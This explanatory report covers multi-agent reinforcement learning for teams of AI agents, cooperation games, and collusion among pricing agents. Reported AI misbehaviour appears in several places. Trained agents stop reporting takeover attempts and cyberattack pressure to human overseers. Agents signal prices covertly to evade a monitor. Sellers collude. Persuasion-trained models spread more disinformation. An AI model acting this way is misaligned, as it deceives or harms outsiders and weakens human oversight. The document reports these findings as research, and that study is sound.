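Freezing the subagents gives the orchestrator partners that behave the same way throughout training, and no subagent is penalised for another's mistake. The orchestrator's score is still noisy, because a sensible instruction can fail when a subagent carries it out badly. The subagents also can't learn from the team's results, such as when to check each other's work.

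DeepSeek changed the reward instead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, describes a reward that combines the team's performance on the task, a bonus that encourages agents to delegate and to message each other, and a penalty for delay. DeepSeek measures delay by adding up the time along the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. If a lead agent plans for 10 minutes, two teammates then work in parallel for 30 and 20 minutes, and the lead spends 5 minutes combining the results, the delay is 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 minutes. One agent doing the same work alone would take 65 minutes.

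With General Reasoning's time limit, a team that finished in 45 minutes would earn the same as one that finished in 65, if both met the deadline with equally good work. DeepSeek's penalty makes the faster team score higher. DeepSeek's collaboration bonus also gives agents a direct reason to communicate, which may help them discover delegation early in training. But the bonus makes a rise in messaging hard to interpret, because agents could send more messages to earn it even if the messages don't help.

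DeepSeek reports better results for teams than for single agents at every time limit it tested. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, in which models rebuild programs from scratch, 30.0% of team attempts scored at least 95% after eight hours, compared with 20.4% of single-agent attempts. On FrontierSWE v2, another set of long programming tasks, the average score after 20 hours was 32.9% for teams and 28.2% for single agents.

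DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the strongest team set-up it had observed with the strongest available single-agent baseline, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate true performance. Both sides had the same number of hours, but a team can use more computation in that time than a single agent. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the collaboration bonus from that of the team reward.

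### Did teams do better than one agent?

In General Reasoning's study, the average score across 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 steps, and performance improved on 12 of the benchmarks. The average also covers four team sizes, including a single agent, so the rise does not show how much of the improvement came from teamwork.

A better test is to take the finished model and compare different ways of running it. The researchers compared a single agent, a CEO that could hire eight specialists, a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, and eight agents that worked separately. In the last case, another copy of the model read all eight attempts and chose one.

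The table gives results for seven of the 14 benchmarks on which they ran all four versions, and the average over all 14.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with eight hires | One agent, same tokens as team | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
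| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

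The team's average was about 4 points above the single agent's, but the other two methods achieved most of that gain. Teams did well on work that agents could divide and combine, such as the jobs in JobBench. Separate attempts worked better on web searches, where one agent out of eight may find the answer and the selector can recognise it.

The eight-hire teams showed no clear gain over one agent on the coding benchmarks. They scored lower on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and on ProgramBench they passed 31.2% of the hidden tests, compared with 30.6% for one agent. SWE-Bench Pro had only 51 tasks, each run once, so the fall from 27.5% to 23.5% is a difference of two tasks. Teams with two hires scored 35.3% on the same benchmark. DeepSeek's teams had a larger advantage on ProgramBench, which suggests that the weak coding results may be specific to General Reasoning's model or training,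 although the two developers measured success differently.

The main benefit was speed. The researchers calculated how long each method would take at fixed processing speeds, so that the load on their computers did not affect the comparison. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, and the single agent with the same number of tokens took three times as long. On Terminal-Bench, the team averaged 32 minutes and the separate agents 106. With separate agents, the slowest of eight complete attempts has to finish, and then the selector has to read them all.

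Training may have taught General Reasoning's model to use a team. With eight hires, it scored an average of 3.6 points higher over 16 benchmarks than it did alone, whereas NVIDIA's own trained version of the same base model scored 2.7 points lower and a larger model, Inkling Small, scored 5.2 lower. But those two models had not been trained with this set of tools, so they may have scored lower because of difficulty with the software rather than with teamwork.

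### What changed inside the teams

The researchers looked for specialists that planned or offered to help a teammate. They found this in about 10% of attempts with at least two specialists early in training, and in nearly 60% near the end. In one example, a specialist on a data-compression project posted its findings, offered to write a missing part, and said it was equally happy to hand the work over.

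The average attempt also grew from 1.3 hours at the start of training to 2.5 at the end, which gave agents more time to offer help. If agents had offered help at a constant hourly rate, the longer attempts would have raised the figure from 10% to only about 18%, so most of the change must have another cause.

Longer attempts explain more of the rise in peer review. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, but by the same calculation, longer attempts alone would have raised it to about 63%. Two other measures are evidence of a real increase in reviewing. Tokens spent on reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 an hour, and the share of hires with a reviewing role, such as verifier or auditor, doubled from 13% to 26%.

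Reviews sometimes caught serious errors. In a betting task, an analyst tested a colleague's prediction model on new data and found that its bets lost money. The earlier profits had come from testing the model on its own training data. The CEO told the agent placing the bets to stop. In other cases the reviewer was wrong, as when one analyst "corrected" a colleague's accurate reading of a chemical structure.

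Teams also became more hierarchical. In software projects, the CEO began to hire lead engineers, whose share of all hires rose from about 1% to 11%. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with their 31%, so it was not mainly a manager. The share of plans that split the code between several builders fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

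Having one main builder makes sense when agents can get in each other's way. In the long tasks, agents spent 12% of their working time on coordination when the CEO had one specialist and 30% when it had eight. Among attempts at the same task, teams that coordinated very little or a great deal scored below average. Large teams did best when they spent 15–20% of their time on coordination.

It is less clear whether any agents were free-riding. According to the researchers' fitted curve, a team with eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as a team with one. But many projects had a fixed specification, which limited how much code was needed. On open-ended tasks, eight specialists wrote almost four times as much as one. Lines of code also don't measure testing and review, which many of the specialists were doing by the end.

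The shared reward could have produced all these habits, since it credits an agent for any help that raises the team's total. Other parts of the set-up encouraged them too. The software began every attempt with a CEO, the example data came from a model that had already learned to use such tools, and the base model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about how human companies are organised. The researchers acknowledge that these influences may explain many of their findings. The deadline would also have favoured an efficient division of labour under any reward that depended on finishing the work.

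### Does the cooperation carry over to other games?

To see whether training on a shared reward had made the model more cooperative in general, the researchers tested saved versions of it in games it had not been trained on. The earliest version came from step 50, a quarter of the way through training, so the results show how behaviour changed during most of training but not how it differed from behaviour before reinforcement learning.

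In the public-goods game, agents decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. Their average contribution rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, then fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 51% by step 200. Someone who tested the model only at steps 50 and 100 would have concluded that team training makes agents generous, but testing only at steps 100 and 150 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

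The later versions usually started generously, but contributions shrank from round to round. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed anything in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. With an added stage in which agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, whether or not the agents were generous without the threat of punishment.

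The stag hunt tests trust more than generosity. Eight agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare guarantees 4 points. A stag is worth more, but only if at least six agents hunt it. If fewer do, the stag hunters get less than the hare hunters. An agent does best to hunt the stag if everyone else does, so agents have no reason to exploit each other as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The model's written reasoning became more cautious. The share of agents mentioning the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to between 96% and 100% from step 150 onwards. Explicitly selfish reasoning was slightly less common by the end.

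An agent that cared about the whole group could have made the same choice. If it expected only three others to hunt the stag, it would lose 4 points by joining them and benefit nobody. So the results suggest that agents expected less cooperation from each other, but don't show that they valued each other's payoffs less.

The training method used for tasks such as betting and trading may have encouraged this caution, because it penalises large losses more heavily than ordinary GRPO does. Under this method, a coin toss that either doubles a team's money or loses two-thirds of it scores worse than doing nothing, although it makes a profit on average. The model may have carried this preference for safe outcomes into the stag hunt. If so, the risk-averse training caused the decline in cooperation there, not the shared reward.

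In a third game, agents belonged to rival teams and could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefited everybody. At step 50, they spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. This fell to about 2% around step 150 and rose again to 10–12% near the end. Agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent against the other team, or gave them to their own. The pool was the only option that helped rivals, and it never received more than 1%.

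The researchers also ran a scenario in which eight crew members are running out of air and six can survive if two leave. As training went on, fewer agents left unnecessarily. But in two of the 30 runs at step 200, almost everyone waited for someone else to leave, and the air ran out. The crew had drawn lots, but the draw was not binding, and most of the agents it picked declined to leave.

Agents trained on the sum of everyone's payoffs might be expected to cooperate unconditionally, and those in the experiment by Piche and colleagues did, even with partners who exploited them. These agents had separate payoffs and had to choose between them in every round. General Reasoning's agents worked on joint projects in which they rarely, if ever, had to give up something of their own for a teammate. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to value others' payoffs from this reward. It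 could learn how to get work done in a team, a skill that a selfish agent could also use.

All the tested versions also came from one training run, and the mix of tasks changed during it. The sampling method favoured tasks on which the model's scores were changing quickly, and the researchers added many new tasks as other developers released them. The swings in the public-goods game results may be due to those changes or to chance. A second run with a different random seed would help show which results are repeatable.

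### Fewer reports to humans

The researchers also tested how the model behaved when it came across wrongdoing in three scenarios. In the first, a group of agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack in order to pass an evaluation. In each case the agents could report the problem to a person outside the group.

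The model almost always refused to take part. No agent took control from the committee in any of 300 runs, and none joined the attack. At least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report at every stage of training.

Reporting was much less stable:

| Scenario | What the researchers counted | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to a human overseer | 100% | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
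| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 3% or less from step 150 | 0% |
| False safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 68% at step 190 | 53% |

In the first two scenarios the decline lasted until the end of training. In the third, reporting recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

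The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. In the takeover scenario, between 88% and 98% of them considered using their power to override the committee but decided against it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in nearly every run until step 180, but the agents usually didn't do it. The share of runs in which an agent considered it fell to 70% at step 200.

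The researchers ran each version of the model 30 times in each scenario. That is enough to establish a fall from 77% to almost nothing, but smaller differences could be chance. In the cyberattack scenario, they also had to change the model that played the agents pressing for the attack, starting with the tests at step 186. Reporting had nearly disappeared by then, so the change can't explain the main result, but it could have contributed to the later drop in runs in which anyone considered raising the alarm.

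### Was the shared reward the cause?

The researchers call this pattern insularity. They hypothesise that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, so the agents learned to concentrate on what happened inside it. They say that their experiments do not isolate the cause.

The time limit makes the hypothesis more plausible. Training does not discourage an action that leaves the team's score unchanged, but sending a report takes time, and in up to half of the attempts the team was still working when time ran out. In those attempts, a message to an outsider would have slightly reduced the score the team could reach. Training might therefore have made the model less inclined to spend time on anything unrelated to the score, even though typical tasks, such as rebuilding a piece of software, probably gave agents little to report.

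The hypothesis explains the refusals less well. Training did not reward agents for refusing to sign a false document either, yet they kept refusing. Perhaps refusal lasted because an agent can refuse by not acting, while a report requires an extra step. That would explain the difference, but the cause would then be pressure to avoid extra steps rather than the lack of a reward.

It is also unclear why engineers started reporting the false safety document again after step 170. The researchers had not changed the shared reward or begun to reward reports. Either something else in the training affected reporting, such as the changing mix of tasks, or the behaviour varies a good deal between versions of the model.

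Another possible explanation is that each agent assumed a teammate would act, as the crew members seem to have done when the air was running out. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people. Training in teams could produce it under any reward, because a specialist in a team learns that other specialists will handle most problems. A similar decline may occur even without a team. *Avalon-M1* cites earlier work in which single agents reported less wrongdoing when their tasks were more complex or they had more alternatives to reporting.

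The study's results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers did not train a version of the model on a different reward. They lacked the computing power to train a single-agent version on the same tasks, and they did not train a team in which each agent was rewarded for its own results.

A controlled experiment would compare three sets of training runs, all starting from the same model and using the same tasks, time limits, hiring penalties and amount of computation. The first set would use the shared reward. The second would train each agent's tokens only on the rewards its own actions earned, which the existing software could support because it already records which agent's action produced each reward. The third would train one agent working alone. Each set would need several random seeds, and researchers would need to test the model both before and during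 reinforcement learning.

If reporting fell in the shared-reward teams but not in the own-return teams, the shared reward would be the likely cause. If it fell in both kinds of team but not in the single agent, working in a team would be the more likely cause. If it fell in all three, the cause would have to be something they have in common, such as the time limit or the tasks.

Training each agent on its own return would also change how the teams behave during training. A tester whose work never earns points directly would get no credit for helping the engineer, and might stop helping. The two kinds of team would then have different experiences as well as different rewards. To remove the difference in experience, researchers could train two copies of the model on the shared-reward team's recorded attempts, one with shared credit and the other with individual credit. This would work only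 for a short period of training, because recorded attempts become less useful as the model changes.

The researchers plan to reward agents for external reporting and whistleblowing in future work. A model that earns points for every report may also report people who have done nothing wrong, so tests would need to include harmless situations that resemble wrongdoing. Even if the reward restored reporting, this would not prove that the lack of a reward had caused the decline, because a strong enough incentive could reverse a decline with a different cause.

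## When does cooperation between agents become collusion against others?

The reward in General Reasoning's study included the payoffs of every agent on the team and nobody else's. Excluding outsiders usually does them no harm when the team is proving a theorem or rebuilding a program. But if the agents are sellers, the same kind of reward leads them to charge buyers more.

### One market under four rewards

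Alice and Bob sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make. The price falls as they make more, and their profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If they make 8 units between them, they earn 4 on each.

Buyers gain the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. At total output Q, their combined gain is Q²/2, which is 32 when Q is 8.

Suppose Alice makes one more small unit. She earns the margin, 12 − Q, on that unit, but the price also falls on everything the two already sell. If Alice makes a units and Bob makes b, the lower price costs her a and him b, and it saves buyers Q. With a weight of λ on Bob's profit and μ on the buyers' gain, Alice's reward is highest when

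12 − Q − a − λb + μQ = 0

Bob faces the same condition. If both make the same amount, each makes 12/(3 + λ − 2μ) units. The table gives the results for four choices of weights.

| Whose payoffs count | λ | μ | Total output | Price minus cost | Each seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Sum of all payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's own | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Both sellers' | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
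| Both sellers' and the buyers' | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| The seller's own and the buyers' | 0 | 1 | 24 | −12 | −144 | 288 | 0 |

(When λ is 1, the condition fixes only the total, and the table assumes that the sellers split it equally.)

The sellers face a social dilemma. Both do better if each makes 3 units instead of 4, but either can then gain by making more. A shared reward solves this problem for them, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, the sellers gain 4 in total and the buyers lose 14.

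Any positive λ raises the price in this market because the sellers can adjust their output gradually, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma λ had no effect below a threshold. At λ = 0.5 the sellers together make about 6.9 units and buyers gain about 23.5. A weight μ on buyers' gains lowers the price, and it cancels the effect of λ when it is half as large. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, output is back to 8 units.

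### Shared rewards and threats of punishment

Sellers trained on a shared reward behave as if they had merged into one company. Alice has no incentive to undercut Bob, because his losses lower her reward as much as her own do. They keep output at 6 even if they meet only once.

Own-return sellers can reach the same output if they meet repeatedly and punish each other for making more. Suppose each makes 3 units until somebody makes more, after which both return to the Nash output of 4 units each forever. If Alice deviates while Bob makes 3, her best output is 4.5, which earns her 20.25 in that round instead of 18. From then on she earns 16. By the formula for grim trigger given earlier, keeping to 3 units is at least as good when

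δ ≥ (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) = 2.25/4.25 ≈ 0.53

At δ = 0.9, staying at 3 units is worth 180 in total, while deviating is worth 164.25. This is one case of the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff in a repeated game. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman for the theorem.

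Buyers gain 18 in either case. An investigator can tell the two routes apart with the test used for the petrol stations, by making Alice raise her output to 4.5 and watching Bob. If Bob enforces the arrangement, he raises his output from 3 to 4. If he shares Alice's reward and expects her to keep producing 4.5, his best reply is to cut his output to 1.5, which keeps the total at 6.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) defines collusion by this kind of enforcement, not by high prices or profits. Under this definition, the sellers with a shared reward are not colluding, although buyers pay just as much. A test for punishment alone would therefore clear them, so the investigator also has to find out what reward the developer used.

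The two routes also differ in what training must teach. With a shared reward, training can strengthen restraint directly. Sellers rewarded for their own return have to discover punishment, and the models that Piche and colleagues trained this way did not discover it and became greedy. Greed was bad for everyone in those games, but in this market it would protect the buyers. A method such as Advantage Alignment, which taught self-interested agents to enforce cooperation, might therefore teach sellers to enforce a high price. The games in that study had no buyers, so it offers no evidence either way. Some simpler pricing algorithms did learn to punish price cuts.

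### Adding outsiders to the reward

Giving full weight to everyone produces the best total in the table, but few companies would choose a reward that leaves them with no profit. A designer who wanted to include buyers in the reward would also have trouble measuring their gain, because sales records show the price and the number sold, but not how much more each buyer would have paid.

Mistakes in that estimate change what the agents do. Suppose the designer sets both weights to 1 but underestimates the buyers' gain by half. The sellers then make 8 units, as if each had been trained only on its own profit. If the designer instead overestimates the gain by a quarter, the sellers make 16 units and lose 4 on each.

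Making sellers pay for harm is an alternative that requires less information. Suppose sellers have to pay a penalty that averages half of anything they charge above the competitive margin of 4. Two sellers who share a reward and make 6 units earn 36, but they overcharge by 2 on each unit and expect to pay 6, which leaves 30. If they make 8 units, they pay nothing and keep 32. The regulator needs to know the competitive price but not what the product is worth to each buyer. The penalty can only bring output up to 8, however, because sellers owe nothing once they charge the competitive price.

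Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a charge of this type on prompted DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. Deducting expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the Nash level, while a written warning only partly reduced them.

The last row of the table shows a different problem, in which Alice counts her own profit and the buyers' gain but not Bob's profit. Suppose each seller makes 6 units, so the price equals the cost. If Alice makes one more, the lower price costs her 6, costs Bob 6 and saves buyers 12. She ignores Bob's loss, so her reward rises by 6 although the total gain is zero. Bob does the same, and they end up selling 24 units in total, each at 12 below cost.

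A smaller weight on buyers avoids this. With λ = 0, a μ of 0.5 gives an output of 12. But the right weight depends on the number of sellers. Five own-return sellers need a μ of 0.2 to reach the same output, and if the designer leaves it at 0.5, they together make about 17 units and lose about 5 on each unit. Full weight on all the sellers and the buyers gives an output of 12 however many sellers there are.

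The designer also has to decide who the outsiders are. Suppose making each unit releases smoke that does 6 points of damage to the neighbours. The total payoff, including the neighbours', is then 16 when sellers care only about themselves, 18 when they share a reward, and 0 when their shared reward also includes the buyers' payoffs. The restraint that hurts buyers now produces the best total, and a reward that includes buyers but omits the neighbours produces the worst.

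Some restraint harms nobody, as when the agents in Commons Harvest let the apples grow back. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes tests in which Piatti and colleagues prompted 15 language models to share a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A regulator who treated every agreement to reduce output as collusion would stop such agents from agreeing to catch fewer fish to save the fishery, which future customers also need.

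### When competition hurts outsiders

In the two-seller market, buyers do better when the sellers are rivals. If each seller's reward is its lead over the other (λ = −1), output rises to 12, the same as when the rewards count everyone's welfare. This works because a seller can get ahead only by making more, which lowers the price. If a seller can also get ahead by misleading people, training will strengthen that behavior too.

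In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. During training, a model wrote competing versions from the same source. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, then explained what they thought and chose a favourite.

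The researchers used two training methods, neither of them GRPO. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most readers preferred, including the reasoning behind it. The text-feedback method also trains the model to predict what each reader thought. The instructions told the models to be truthful, but only the readers' preferences determined which version the models learned to imitate. Any loss to readers from believing a false claim did not count, so μ was 0 in the terms used here.

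The table shows the results for text feedback. The win margin is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The last two columns give the percentage of texts that another model, GPT-4o, judged to misrepresent the product or to contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win margin (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
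| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article said at least 78.

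The clearest effect is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled in all three of the judge's runs. The evidence that Llama's sales pitches became more misleading is much weaker, because two of the three runs showed exactly the same rate before and after training. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more false claims.

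The study's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback and amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by traits such as age and income instead of detailed biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist rhetoric in elections by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They count populism as a harm, though they acknowledge that it can express genuine public feeling. They also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 comparisons people preferred the trained Llama's version to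 the untrained one's, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for sales. However, the simulated readers could not check a claim or return a product, and real customers might learn to avoid a seller who misled them.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training on readers' approval. A seller with no rivals might exaggerate just as much if it learned from the same readers' approval. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a single seller, with no rivals, to negotiate with several buyers and rewarded it only for its own surplus. The seller learned to extract more from them. Some of that gain may not have left buyers worse off, because the seller also became better at matching products to the people who valued them most.

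Training agents on their own returns can even leave the competitors worse off as a group. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train bargaining agents on their own profits, which made them better negotiators but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the outcome favoured sellers and total welfare fell below that of untrained agents. In this game the buyer always values the product more than the seller does, and the price only determines how they divide the gain, so lower welfare means that more negotiations ended without a deal.

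### Prompted sellers in auctions and divided markets

Some studies have looked for collusion among models that researchers only prompted, and did not train, to earn as much as possible.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metal market in which five buyers and five sellers, all language models, submitted offers over 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one unit per round. In one experiment, the sellers were all GPT-4.1 and could message each other in half of the 20 sessions.

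Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices. Their average trade price was 90.5, compared with 87.7 without messages, but their total profit was 451, compared with 613. These averages imply roughly 43 completed trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Each time a trade fails, the buyer and seller miss a gain of 20 they could have shared, so holding out for a high price seems to have hurt both sides. But the uncertainty ranges for both price and profit overlap, so chance could explain the differences.

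The researchers treat 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between 80 and 100. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price in that range would let everyone trade, so a price slightly above 90 is weak evidence of collusion. The researchers also found messages that openly propose a common price, which are better evidence. When an overseer limited sellers to five characters per message, some continued to signal with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for lower prices.

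Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. Lin and colleagues had pairs of prompted agents choose how much of two products to make over 50 rounds, without telling them the number of rounds. In the main version, one firm could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise their own firm's long-run profit.

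In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and buyers gained about 73% of what they would have gained in the one-round Nash equilibrium. They would have gained 67% if both firms had set the most profitable output for their own product. By the study's demand formula, each firm would then earn 1,800 a round, compared with 1,444 in the equilibrium. A firm that started selling the other product as well would earn an extra 200 in that round. If its rival responded by competing permanently, staying out of the other market would be more profitable whenever the discount factor δ was at least 0.36.

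The firms never re-entered a market they had left. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, and some of the agents' notes mentioned retaliation. But the researchers did not force a firm to re-enter to see how its rival would respond. The prompt also told agents that making little or none of a product could be sensible when its cost was high, which could have led each firm to specialise without considering its rival. Costs can't easily explain another run, in which the firms divided the market even though their costs differed by only 1.

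Agents can divide a market without charging monopoly prices. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again using prompts alone, and found severe market division in 50% of 90 runs. Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompt did not reliably improve the results.

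The researchers then added a program that monitored the firms' output and market shares, issued warnings and deducted fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Severe division fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs. Unlike the ban, the fines changed what the firms earned, which probably explains much of the difference, although the notices the firms received about their status every round may also have contributed. The measure of severity depends only on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, so the drop doesn't show how much buyers saved.

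## What did pricing algorithms learn without being told to collude?

The sellers in the last few experiments were language models, which could read instructions and already knew a good deal about markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used much simpler programs that started with no knowledge of the market. Two such sellers, each rewarded only for its own profit, learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too. Economists still disagree about whether the programs had learned to punish each other or had only failed to find profitable price cuts.

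### How tabular Q-learning works

The programs used tabular Q-learning, which is older and simpler than the methods that train language models. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate in the current row, sees what it earns, and corrects that one cell:

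new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor from earlier sections. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the highest estimate in the next row is 6. With δ = 0.95, the result is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. If α is 0.15, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.15.

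Every other cell stays the same, so the program learns nothing about prices it did not charge. To fill in the table, it sometimes has to pick a price at random. Calvano and colleagues' sellers at first chose prices entirely at random, then did so less and less often, until they almost always chose the price that looked best.

### Two sellers in a simulated market

In the main experiment, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 chose simultaneously from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each seller remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation.

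Buyers shifted gradually to the cheaper seller as the price gap grew. Under the study's demand formula, if Alice and Bob both charge 1.78, each sells to 41% of potential buyers and the other 17% buy nothing. If Alice cuts her price to 1.60, her share rises to 59% and Bob's falls to 29%. Her profit per potential buyer rises from 0.323 to 0.355, as long as Bob keeps charging 1.78.

The researchers ran the market 1,000 times for each combination of settings and stopped each run once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took between 400,000 and several million periods. They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The average gain was 85% with the settings they studied most closely, and between 70% and 90% across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration they tried. It fell to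 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had finished learning, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of runs.

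After a small forced price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. The researchers argue that this further drop suggests punishment, because prices that were simply returning to their usual level would not be expected to fall further first.

The experiments also included sellers for which threats could not work, because they had no memory or put little weight on the future. When that weight, δ, was 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Sellers with no memory also made only modest gains. The available prices did not include the exact competitive price, and rounding up could by itself produce a gain of about 12%, so these sellers were competing almost fully.

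### How a good price can look bad

High prices can also come from a mistake in learning. Suppose Alice and Bob sell the same product at a cost of 2 and can each charge 7 or 10. Each round has one sale, which goes to the cheaper seller or is split if their prices are equal. If one charges 7 and the other charges 10, the cheaper seller earns 5 and the other earns nothing. They earn 2.5 each if both charge 7 and 4 each if both charge 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which 7 is the better price whatever the other seller does.

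Neither seller has a memory or cares about future rounds, and both have a learning rate of 0.2. After some early experiments, both estimate that charging 7 earns 4 and charging 10 earns 3.3. So both charge 7, and each earns only 2.5 because the other did the same. Over three rounds, their estimate for 7 drops from 4 to 3.7, 3.46 and then 3.27. This is below their estimate of 3.3 for 10, so both switch to 10, earn 4 each, and raise their estimate for 10 toward 4. Their estimate for 7 stays at 3.27, although either seller could now earn 5 by charging it.

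If Alice had also worked out that a price of 10 would have earned nothing in those three rounds, her estimate for that price would have fallen to about 1.7 and she would have kept charging 7.

The example can even produce something that looks like a punishment. Once the estimates for 10 have almost reached 4, force Alice to charge 7 for one round and let both sellers keep learning:

| Round | Alice charges | Bob charges | Alice earns | Bob earns |
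|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Bob's bad result in round 1 makes 10 look worse than 7, so he cuts his price, and the same happens to Alice a round later. After a few rounds at 7, both abandon that price again. Alice earns 12.5 over the first five rounds, compared with 20 if she had stayed at 10. Bob cannot remember what Alice charged, so he is not punishing her, though someone who saw only the prices might conclude that he was.

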